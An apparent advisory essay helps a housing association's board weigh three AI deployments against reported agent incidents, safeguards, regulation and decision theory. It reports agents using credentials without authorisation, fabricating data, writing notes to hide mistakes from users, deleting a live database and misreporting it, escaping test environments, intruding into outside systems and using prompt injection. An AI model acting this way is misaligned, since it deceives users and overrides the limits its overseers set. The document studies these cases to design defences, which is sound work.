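Organisations can already buy agents that act. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents that work across healthcare software, much the same kind of product as C.

Some of the best evidence on quiet failures comes from six reports that OpenAI released in September. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that was asked a routine question about earnings in a Californian county. It used an access key without authorisation, still could not get the figures, and made them up, presenting them as data from the source the user wanted. Another model found the right answer to a question about large lakes, then uploaded a file to the internet without asking so that it could cite the file. During training, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote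 notes for their own later use that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

A housing officer could have asked either question. The county case combined unauthorised access with misreporting. The lake case is a small example of meeting a requirement while defeating its purpose, because a citation to a file the model itself uploaded proves nothing. Still, the lake model was unreleased, and GPT-5.6 Sol's notes date from its training. OpenAI also warned against using the reports to judge how often such incidents happen, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

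The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including escapes from test environments and faked results. That is too many to be isolated accidents, but a customer cannot calculate how often such misbehaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many runs the cases came from.

Cases have also occurred in ordinary commercial use. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly. The agent already had the power to change the database, so it did not have to break in. C would have similar power over the association's records.

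B's most likely failure has a precedent too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had made an ordinary mistake and showed no sign of evading control, but a landlord whose chatbot told a tenant the wrong rent might be held responsible in the same way.

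These commercial cases are much milder than AISI's, and AISI says there is no clear indication that agents behave as its own did outside tests. This is some evidence that agents in ordinary use don't invent identities or attack strangers, but it is limited because such behaviour is easy to miss. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only through a retrospective review of billions of runs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI flagged two as "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

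The law firm Lowenstein seems about right in its advice to organisations that deploy agents. It wrote that the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical".

### Four kinds of exposure

AI can harm the association through its own agent, someone else's agent, criminals, or the loss of a service it depends on. The table rates how much each deployment would add to the association's existing exposure, before any safeguards. The ratings are judgements, and a board with different systems could reasonably change them.

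| Kind of exposure | A, drafting assistant | B, tenant chatbot | C, back-office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by the association's own AI system | Low | Medium | High |
| Harm by someone else's agent | None | Low | Medium |
| Attack by criminals using AI | Low | High | High |
| Loss of service | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings for harm caused by the association's own system depend on what each deployment can do. Deployment C can pay, delete and send without human review, B can only disclose or misinform, and A can only draft.

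An organisation that refuses AI can still be affected by other people's agents. Services Australia had not deployed the agent that entered its portal. OpenAI's agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum whose operators had not deployed them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude published malicious software intended for a fictional company. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security firm that Claude had no information about, and Claude then used that firm's credentials to get further into its systems.

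This exposure depends mostly on how well the association maintains its existing computers. The Medicare portal was a legacy system, and Claude entered its three targets without exploiting any complex weakness. If the board refuses all three deployments, an old tenant portal will be no harder to enter.

B adds a little exposure because it gives visiting agents another way to ask for records. C adds more if contractors start using agents to send their invoices. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them, and C might also act on a mistaken demand from a contractor's agent.

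Criminals can use AI to write convincing fake invoices whether or not the association has any AI. But deploying AI also exposes it to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. One of the agents in AISI's test tried to plant such instructions for other AI systems, although nobody had told it to. Refusing to deploy AI protects against this, because the association then has no AI system to read the instructions.

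C is the obvious target for prompt injection because it reads documents from outsiders and can send them money. B is rated just as high because anyone can talk to it for as long as they like, and it can read every tenant's record, including addresses that must stay secret. A complaint that an officer pastes into A could also contain hidden instructions, but the likely result is an odd draft that the officer throws away.

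Loss of service is the least dramatic of the four and perhaps the most likely. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June lasted about 18 days. If C stopped for that long, about 250 invoices would pile up, and a finance team that had cut posts might not be able to clear them. Without B, tenants would have to telephone, and losing A would be a nuisance. Since all three deployments use the same model, they would probably stop on the same day, so tenants would be phoning about repairs while the association was unable to pay its repair contractors.

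Developers also retire models permanently. Even with plenty of notice, the association would then have to run C on a replacement that might behave differently. The three Claude models in Anthropic's review each responded differently to signs that their targets were real. A replacement could make C safer or more dangerous, and the association might not find out which until C had run on it for some time.

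### From small failures to large ones

The finance director could accept all of this and still object that it has nothing to do with extinction. The known damage was modest. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic saw no evidence that any model in its runs pursued a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents often got in one another's way. On this view, the summer's incidents show that developers tested persistent software carelessly and should take more care.

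People who fear extinction can reply that their argument never depended on malice. They worry about a system that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody wanted and has become too capable to stop. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI's agents did "genie behavior", presumably because genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher did not intend.

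The Hugging Face attack fits this description fairly well. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. These are useful for almost any goal, so a far more capable system with a different task might seek them too. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

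This reply is convincing about the mechanism, but the extinction argument also requires that the behaviour persist as models become more capable and that people eventually lose the ability to stop it.

Evidence for the first claim is mixed. OpenAI saw unauthorised communication between agents become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. However, only the newest of the three Claude models stopped of its own accord. Anthropic rightly notes that this pattern comes from three isolated incidents, and more testing might not confirm it.

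The incidents are much weaker evidence for the second claim. AISI contained its agents within roughly an hour of discovering what they were doing. People took weeks or months to discover the Medicare intrusion and the break-ins by Claude, which shows that an agent can go unnoticed for a long time, but not that people couldn't have stopped those agents once they noticed them. Richards and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would still need people to run its power stations, and the incidents are not evidence against that.

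A board should still be somewhat more worried about extinction than it was before the summer, because AISI says that deception in pursuit of a goal was largely theoretical until recently. It should raise its estimate of a major cyber disaster by much more. For Amodei's botnet, agents would have to do what they did in July on a far larger scale and with greater skill, but they would not have to manage without people. Such a disaster could take down the association's website and payments even if the board had refused all three deployments.

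## Which safeguards answer which part of a warning

Premise 4 requires the association to have an option that reduces the danger, and most advisers favoured better controls over refusal. A safeguard is a measure that makes a harm less likely, smaller or easier to reverse. Each safeguard works only against some harms, so a board that fears one harm can easily pay for protection against another.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers choose safeguards in industries such as nuclear power. They identify a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and work out the path by which it could hurt someone. They then choose a measure that breaks the path and collect evidence that it works. Somebody has to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk, or spend more on reducing it.

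For example, the hazard with fake invoices is that C can pay anyone whose invoice it accepts. A criminal could exploit this by billing for a repair that never took place. A list of approved bank accounts, enforced by the bank, would block most such payments. Training staff in responsible AI would not prevent this fraud, and neither would the developer's filters against hacking. The association can test the list by having C try to pay an account that isn't on it. The residual risk comes from dishonest contractors already on the list, and from criminals who persuade someone to add them.

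Suppose 20 fake invoices arrive in a year and C would pay half of them. A reviewer who wrongly approves four in ten bad payments would reduce those ten to four. If the list then stopped nine in ten of the remaining payments, 0.4 a year would get through, or two every five years. These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two measures fail independently. A criminal who had taken over a real contractor's email and asked for a change of bank details might well get past both.

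Engineers try to remove a hazard before trying to reduce its risk. The association can remove the hazard with B by keeping secret addresses out of the records the chatbot can read. B then can't reveal them, however cleverly a violent former partner questions it. The few tenants affected would have to telephone instead.

### What each party can do

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides developers' own measures into security against theft or escape of a model, safeguards against misuse, and processes that produce evidence of safety where the first two fall short. A customer can carry out almost none of these measures. The table shows who can act on each mechanism in the warnings. It divides loss of control and misuse by where the harm starts, because a landlord can do a lot about its own AI agent but nothing about one in a developer's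 laboratory.

| Mechanism | What the deploying organisation can do | What only the developer can do | What only a government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of the organisation's own agent | Limit its permissions and spending, read its logs, keep a way to stop it | Train the model to stay within its task | Require developers to report incidents |
| Loss of control of an agent in a laboratory | Nothing | Contain and monitor agents during training and tests | Inspect laboratories and halt unsafe training |
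| Misuse by criminals against the organisation | Confirm bank details by telephone, repair old systems | Filter requests and close criminals' accounts | Prosecute |
| Misuse to cause mass death, such as with a biological weapon | Nothing | Filter requests and restrict access to the model | Control dangerous materials |
| AI that builds its successors | Nothing | Slow down and test each model before using it to build the next | Set speed limits and agree them with other states |
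| Theft of a model | Nothing | Protect the model's weights | Counter foreign espionage |

The association can do nothing about four of the six rows, which include most of the routes to extinction that people worry about. It could refuse to buy, but that would work only through *c*, the deployment's contribution, and no setting on C changes *c*. The association does hold passwords for the model, but someone who stole them could only use the model at the association's expense, not copy it. If the board member fears AI that builds its successors, limiting C's payments does not reduce that danger, and the finance director shouldn't offer a limit as reassurance.

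### Measures within a landlord's reach

Narrow permissions provide most of the protection. To pay a plumber, C has to read invoices and repair orders. It doesn't need to see notes about a tenant's health, delete records, or email anyone except the contractor and the tenant concerned. It also shouldn't mark repairs complete. Under the original plan, C would have done this and then paid on that basis, supplying the evidence for its own payments. Finance departments split such duties between two people for the same reason. A tenant or housing officer can confirm the repair instead.

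These limits belong in the settings of the bank and the records system, because an agent may not follow instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

C should also have its own login and its own bank account. If C uses a finance officer's login, the logs won't show which of them made a payment, and blocking C's access would also lock out the officer.

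How well a spending limit protects C depends on how often someone reads the log. The most C can lose before anyone notices is roughly its daily limit multiplied by the number of days until someone looks. If the limit is £5,000 and someone reads the log every working morning, C could lose £15,000 over a weekend, or £5,000 if the bank refuses weekend payments. If nobody looked for twelve weeks, which is how long it took Services Australia to hear about the intrusion into its portal, C could lose £420,000.

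The association can introduce C in stages. For the first ten weeks, C might only propose payments while staff decide as usual, which would cover about 1,000 invoices. Even a trial with no mistakes couldn't rule out an error rate of 0.3%, or 15 wrong payments a year, because an agent with that error rate has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 payments. The trial can still reveal common faults cheaply, and the association should repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

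Finally, staff need a way to stop C that doesn't depend on C's cooperation, such as cancelling its access to the bank, and a way to manage without it. Another 18-day suspension would leave about 250 invoices. At ten minutes each, one person who still knew how to pay them by hand could clear them in 42 hours, a little over a working week. Staff could stay in practice by paying one day's invoices by hand each month.

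### How often human reviewers miss errors

Recent experiments suggest that having a person approve anything C can't undo gives less protection than most people would expect.

Yan recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject each action still allowed 40% of these, and averaged about eight seconds per decision. Some participants had an AI model screen the actions. The model flagged all seven, but these participants still approved 46% of them.

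Other participants wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group let through the most, at 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Their few "never" rules blocked everything they covered, but only because the simulation had already sorted the actions correctly. When Yan tested software that sorts real tools into such categories, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

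Yan worked alone and without an ethics review. The unrequested actions were mostly mild. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, and 88% of participants who had to approve each action allowed it. Excluding that call, the share of unrequested actions they allowed falls from 40% to 32%. Finance officers handling real money would presumably take more care than people paid $10 to take part in a simulation.

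Programming expertise helps reviewers catch faults in an AI agent's code, but even advanced programmers miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python completed tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 79% of those misses they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have achieved little. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

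People who caught the fault had spent nearly twice as long on the task, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Participants also seemed more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task straight after one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and checking code is harder than checking most invoices. Participants did best on the task most like C's work, which involved adding up charges and refunds, where they caught 75% of the faults.

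A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, and found that people using it located errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Reviewers also get tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that weak human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and recommends prompts that make clear what an action will do and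 whether it is reversible.

If an officer approved all 5,000 of C's invoices at eight seconds each, the work would take 11 hours a year and probably stop few bad payments. At five minutes each it would take 417 hours, which might use up much of the saving the finance director wanted. The association would do better to require approval less often and allow more time for each one, perhaps only for new contractors, changed bank details and payments over £500. It could also plant fake invoices among the real ones, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons, to measure how many the officer catches and perhaps keep them alert.

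### A safety case for C, and a shorter one for A

A safety case arranges these measures into an argument that a colleague can attack. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. Feakins and colleagues mention high-rise building safety among its later uses, so a landlord with tower blocks may already employ someone who has written one. The case for C could fit on a page:

- Claim: C, running on the current model, is safe enough to pay confirmed repair invoices of up to £500 to contractors on the approved list, and to email those contractors and the tenants concerned from fixed templates. It may only propose anything else.
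- Argument: C can't pay a stranger, because the bank would refuse. It can't invent a completed repair, because a tenant or officer confirms each one. If it fails in a way nobody foresaw, it can lose at most £5,000 before someone reads the log, and staff can stop it without its help.
- Evidence: Test payments to unlisted accounts failed. C's proposals agreed with correct staff decisions on 1,000 invoices. Staff cut off its access in a drill and paid a day's invoices by hand. The approving officer caught at least 27 of 30 planted fakes.
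- Weakest point: the officer who approves larger payments. Thirty planted fakes are a small sample, and the officer may become less careful after months without a real one.
- Withdrawal: C goes back to proposing payments if it tries to get round any limit, if the officer catches fewer than 27 of the next 30 fakes, or if the supplier changes the model.

The evidence here is what the association would need, and it has none of it yet. Until it does, C should pay nobody.

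Someone then has to accept the residual risk, most naturally the finance director, who wants the savings. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the person responsible can stop adding measures once the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose the association considered a five-minute human check on each of 4,000 small invoices a year. At £20 an hour, the checks would cost about £6,700. If C wrongly pays one in 10,000 and the average small invoice is £200, perfect checks would save only £80 a year, so the association could reasonably leave them out.

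For A, an officer reads each draft before sending it, the supplier's contract forbids training on tenants' letters, and a manager reads a sample every month. A relies on human approval even more than C does, and officers will miss some errors. But a wrong date in a letter about a boiler can be corrected with an apology and a second letter. The association should not use A for the few letters where an error could do serious harm, such as eviction notices. It can then start using A for other letters without a ten-week trial.

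### What to ask a supplier

The association depends on its supplier for information about the model itself. The association should ask for the system card, the developer's published account of how it tested the model and what faults it found. It should also ask who outside the company has evaluated the model, how soon the supplier will report incidents, and how much notice the supplier will give before changing the model.

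A system card describes how the model behaved in the developer's tests, with different tools and permissions from C's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what these systems can do depends on how people prompt them and what they connect them to, and that developers publish such documents unevenly. The most useful parts of a card are the developer's admissions, because the developer had commercial reasons to leave them out. If the developer discloses that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, the association should believe it and check C's reports against the bank statement. A good score on a safety test is much weaker evidence of how C will handle invoices.

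The board should ask which version the outside evaluators tested, who paid them, and what the company kept from them. The contract should name a person at the association whom the supplier must notify of incidents and set a deadline in days, so that a warning doesn't sit unread in a general inbox. A small landlord may have to accept standard terms, and if the supplier won't promise prompt notice, the association's own logs matter more.

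Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

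The details should worry the board more than the totals. Measures against loss of control were among the least developed, and companies often described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had. Many promises used phrases such as "may consider", so customers can't hold the companies to them.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and their practice can be better or worse. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card after promising to share its test results. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch's rating put Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. It also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. A board could reasonably use the scores to question a supplier near the bottom, but not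 to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

A supplier may also offer a safety case for the model. Feakins and colleagues, safety engineering researchers at the University of York, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that developers tend to start these cases once the model is finished, then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and testing is only one step. Engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision already taken "paper safety". Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, goes further, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

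The criticism is fair, although it is aimed mostly at research papers. OpenAI's practice of writing a safety case before a major training run would answer part of it. The York researchers' example is only a sketch, and they don't show that a fuller case would expose a model that was deceiving its developers. For the association, a supplier's safety case is a reason to keep talking to that supplier, but not to raise C's spending limit.

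### What the law and official guidance expect

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties for organisations that deploy AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires such an organisation to follow the supplier's instructions, give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor the system. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

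These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The amendment also softened a separate duty to train staff. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

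A British landlord with British tenants would normally fall outside the Act, and paying plumbers probably isn't a high-risk use. An agent that decided who got a home might be, since access to essential services is a listed field. The Act's duties are still a useful checklist. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that proving oversight takes a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, someone to escalate to, and a record of what happened, and that an organisation chart isn't enough. C's safety case would need only a few more lines to cover these.

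In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues report that organisations following it should specify a system's purpose and requirements, the people it affects and the setting in which it will work. Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach before switching it on, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who use it. This advice is close to the plan for C. The framework mainly addresses mistaken or unauthorised actions, leaked data and disruption to connected systems.

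None of the three calls for a deploying organisation to estimate the chance of human extinction. NIST's framework comes closest, because it recommends stopping development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present until people can manage them. It doesn't explain how a landlord would know whether such risks are present. The EU deals with large-scale risks mainly through separate duties on the developers of the most capable general models.

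A rule that covered extinction would be hard to apply. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of extinction seems to make a risk infinitely severe, which no spending limit could offset. They respond with the "reasonably practicable" test. But for most routes to extinction, a landlord has no practicable safeguard to add, so the board can't use the test to decide whether to buy.

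## Choosing when the odds are disputed and the possible loss has no limit

Premise 5 is that the danger the association avoids is worth more than the benefit it gives up. The standard way to compare the two is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If C had a one-in-ten chance of paying a fake £5,000 invoice this year, the expected loss would be £500, and a £200 safeguard that prevented it would be worth buying. Expected utility theory refines this by allowing an extra pound to matter less to someone who already has plenty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends.

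Multiplying the possible loss by its probability doesn't help a landlord decide when the possible loss is human extinction. Suppose the three deployments are worth a total of £50,000 a year to the association, and the board values a life at £2 million, roughly the figure British road planners have used. Eight billion lives would then be worth £16,000 trillion, and refusing all three deployments would be the better choice if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 320 billion. Nobody could detect an effect that small, yet in this calculation it would outweigh everything else on the board's agenda.

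This reasoning would also extend beyond software. The board's bank may lend to companies that build data centres. Its staff pension fund, if it tracks a global share index, probably owns a little of Anthropic. The finance officer it hires next month might otherwise have worked for an AI developer, or for a charity that tries to restrain one. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a philosophical dialogue, makes the same point about everyday actions, almost any of which has a minuscule chance of affecting humanity's future. Barrett, discussing infinite values in *In Defence of Moderation*, says it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the good and bad chances cancelled out exactly every time, so the board may not be able to rely on that.

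### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to follow expected-value calculations wherever they lead. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) ridicules it with a story in which an unarmed mugger offers Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The deal therefore offers 100 expected happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal, who maximises expected utility, hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

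Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He draws on the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, because each doubling of the prize offsets the halving of its probability. Someone who maximised expected value would therefore pay everything they owned for one game, and would very probably end up poor.

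*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) takes the other side, defending the claim that for any probability above zero and any modest benefit, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the benefit for certain. Wilkinson calls this claim fanaticism and admits that it sounds absurd. In his example, a donor with $2,000 could either be certain of saving one life from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future.

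Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that rejecting it is worse. Someone who always accepts a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a vastly larger prize will end up with almost no chance of winning. If each swap cuts the chance by 1%, about 3,400 swaps take them from certainty to one in a quadrillion. To avoid this, they must refuse at least one swap, even though each looks like an improvement. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism also face other embarrassing implications, such as rankings that depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million.

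Monton's rule has a more practical problem because people can divide almost any risk into pieces small enough to ignore. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone might well ignore that risk, but a person who took it once a day for 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of being hurt. Thousands of organisations that each pay a frontier developer a little have divided a risk in the same way.

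Small size alone is therefore a poor reason for the board to leave out *c*, the deployment's contribution to the danger. A better reason is that nobody knows how large *c* is, or even whether it is positive. Even if the board fully accepted Wilkinson's view, refusing a drafting assistant is unlikely to be the best way to spend £50,000 on preventing extinction. Wilkinson would presumably want the association to stop building homes and fund research instead, which its tenants could fairly call a betrayal.

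### Precaution, and what it would require for C

A precautionary principle tells people to guard against a serious harm before they have proof of it. The version that environmentalists and scientists agreed on at Wingspread in 1998 calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The board member could quote it, but it doesn't specify which measures to take.

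The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed something more exact. He starts from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, maximin would keep people indoors, so Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or extremely insecure.
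2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

For C and extinction, condition 1 holds, since informed estimates run from well under 1% to more than 10% over different periods. Condition 2 holds too, because C's savings are trivial beside human survival. Condition 3 fails, because extinction might follow whether the association deploys C or refuses it, so refusal guarantees no acceptable minimum. Steel's own statement of the conditions, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, explicitly requires the precaution to assure that catastrophe will be avoided. Condition 4 fails as well, because although extinction from AI is credible enough to take seriously, extinction from a landlord's invoice software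 is not. Hopster, who also defends a precautionary principle, finds that writers on the subject seem to agree that the threat must be realistic.

A smaller disaster gives a different result. If C could reach the association's main bank account, it might pay out the money for a winter's repairs. The board can't put a reliable probability on that before a trial. The loss would be unacceptable and is realistic. Giving C its own account with a small balance would prevent it at little cost. All four conditions hold, so Gardiner's principle rules out deploying C without that safeguard. The principle doesn't rule out C with its own account, because losing a small balance would be bad but acceptable.

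Steel objects that conditions this strict make the principle trivial, because several rules that normally disagree would all give the same advice. He has a point here, since any competent finance officer would have capped the account without Gardiner's principle. *There is no core to precaution* makes a broader objection, that no single rule can capture precaution.

The rules can lead to different decisions when the choice is harder. Suppose a guarded C gains £28,000 in a good year and loses £5,000 in a bad one. Under maximin without Gardiner's conditions, the association would refuse, because losing nothing is better than losing £5,000. Minimax regret, another rule for unknown odds, selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what would have been best. Refusing could leave the association £28,000 short and deploying only £5,000, so under this rule it would deploy. A board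 that calls its decision "precautionary" therefore still has to say which rule it means.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. He thinks the principle only seems to help because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain they never had, and picture a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is. All of this applies to refusing C. A tired officer also pays fake invoices, and an officer who is matching bills to repairs has less time for a tenant whose heating has failed.

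Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions apply only when there is a serious threat, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he defines as two tests. The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. The second is efficiency, which means that people should prefer the less burdensome of the precautions that pass the first test.

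The rule "do nothing that might possibly add to the risk of extinction" fails the consistency test for A. Refusing A might also add to that risk, for example by depriving the more careful developer of money, so the rule forbids refusal too. The rule "where there is evidence that agents exceed their tasks, limit what they can reach" passes, since limiting C's reach doesn't cause other agents to exceed their tasks. Efficiency then favours limits over refusal, provided the limits work, because refusal gives up more. Steel also insists that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, so the board can't delay the limits until someone has measured how often C would fail.

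### Keeping a way out

Some decisions are worth postponing because the decision-maker will soon know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for decisions that are hard to undo, such as building on wild land. They introduced the concept of quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when more information is expected.

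For example, suppose a three-year contract for C would bring the association £26,000 in the first year, and a one-year contract only £21,000 because the supplier charges more for it. By the end of that year, the association will know whether the supplier's next model behaves well. There is a 70% chance that it does, and the following two years would then bring £52,000 together. If the model behaves badly and the association cannot leave the contract, the association loses £100,000.

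The three-year contract has an expected value of £32,400. A board that assumed it would always renew would value the one-year contract at £27,400 and choose the longer one. But the board would renew only after good news, so the one-year contract is worth £57,400. The £30,000 difference between the two valuations is the quasi-option value, which here equals the expected loss the board can avoid by not renewing (30% of £100,000). The figures are invented, but the mistake generally favours the longer commitment. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in their model that people who ignore future information tend to commit too soon, though an irreversible step can still be right if its benefits are large enough.

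They also distinguish information that arrives anyway from information that one gets only by acting. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. Similarly, the association can learn most of what it needs to know about C only by using it. If it waited two years, it would learn something about agents in general but little about how C handles invoices from the association's own contractors, so a trial in which C only proposes payments is better than waiting. Information about whether AI threatens everyone will arrive from elsewhere, whatever the association does.

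The association should avoid steps that it could not reverse after bad news. It can cancel C's access in a minute, but it cannot take back an address that a violent man has learned, and it would need months to replace a finance team it had made redundant. It should keep the finance posts through C's first year, even though much of the saving would come from cutting them.

### Changing the chance of catastrophe

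A sensitivity test shows whether changing one input to a decision changes the ranking of the options. Here the input is *P*, the chance that AI causes human extinction during the coming year, set at 0, 1% and 20%. Hubinger's estimate works out at about 1% a year. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* gives Geoffrey Hinton's earlier range as 10% to 20% within 30 years. The 20% setting is deliberately extreme, since it applies the top of his range to a single year.

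All the sums in the test are invented, though some follow from examples already used. C's gain is based on saving half an hour of staff time on each of 5,000 invoices, less £10,000 for the software. Its loss without safeguards is based on ten fake invoices of £5,000 each that staff would have caught. B's loss without safeguards is based on a one-in-20 chance each year that a leaked address leads to a death, valued at £2 million.

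| Deployment | Yearly gain before safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards | Expected loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, drafting assistant | £15,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| B, tenant chatbot | £20,000 | £5,000 | £3,000 | £100,000 |
| C, back-office agent | £40,000 | £12,000 | £2,000 | £50,000 |

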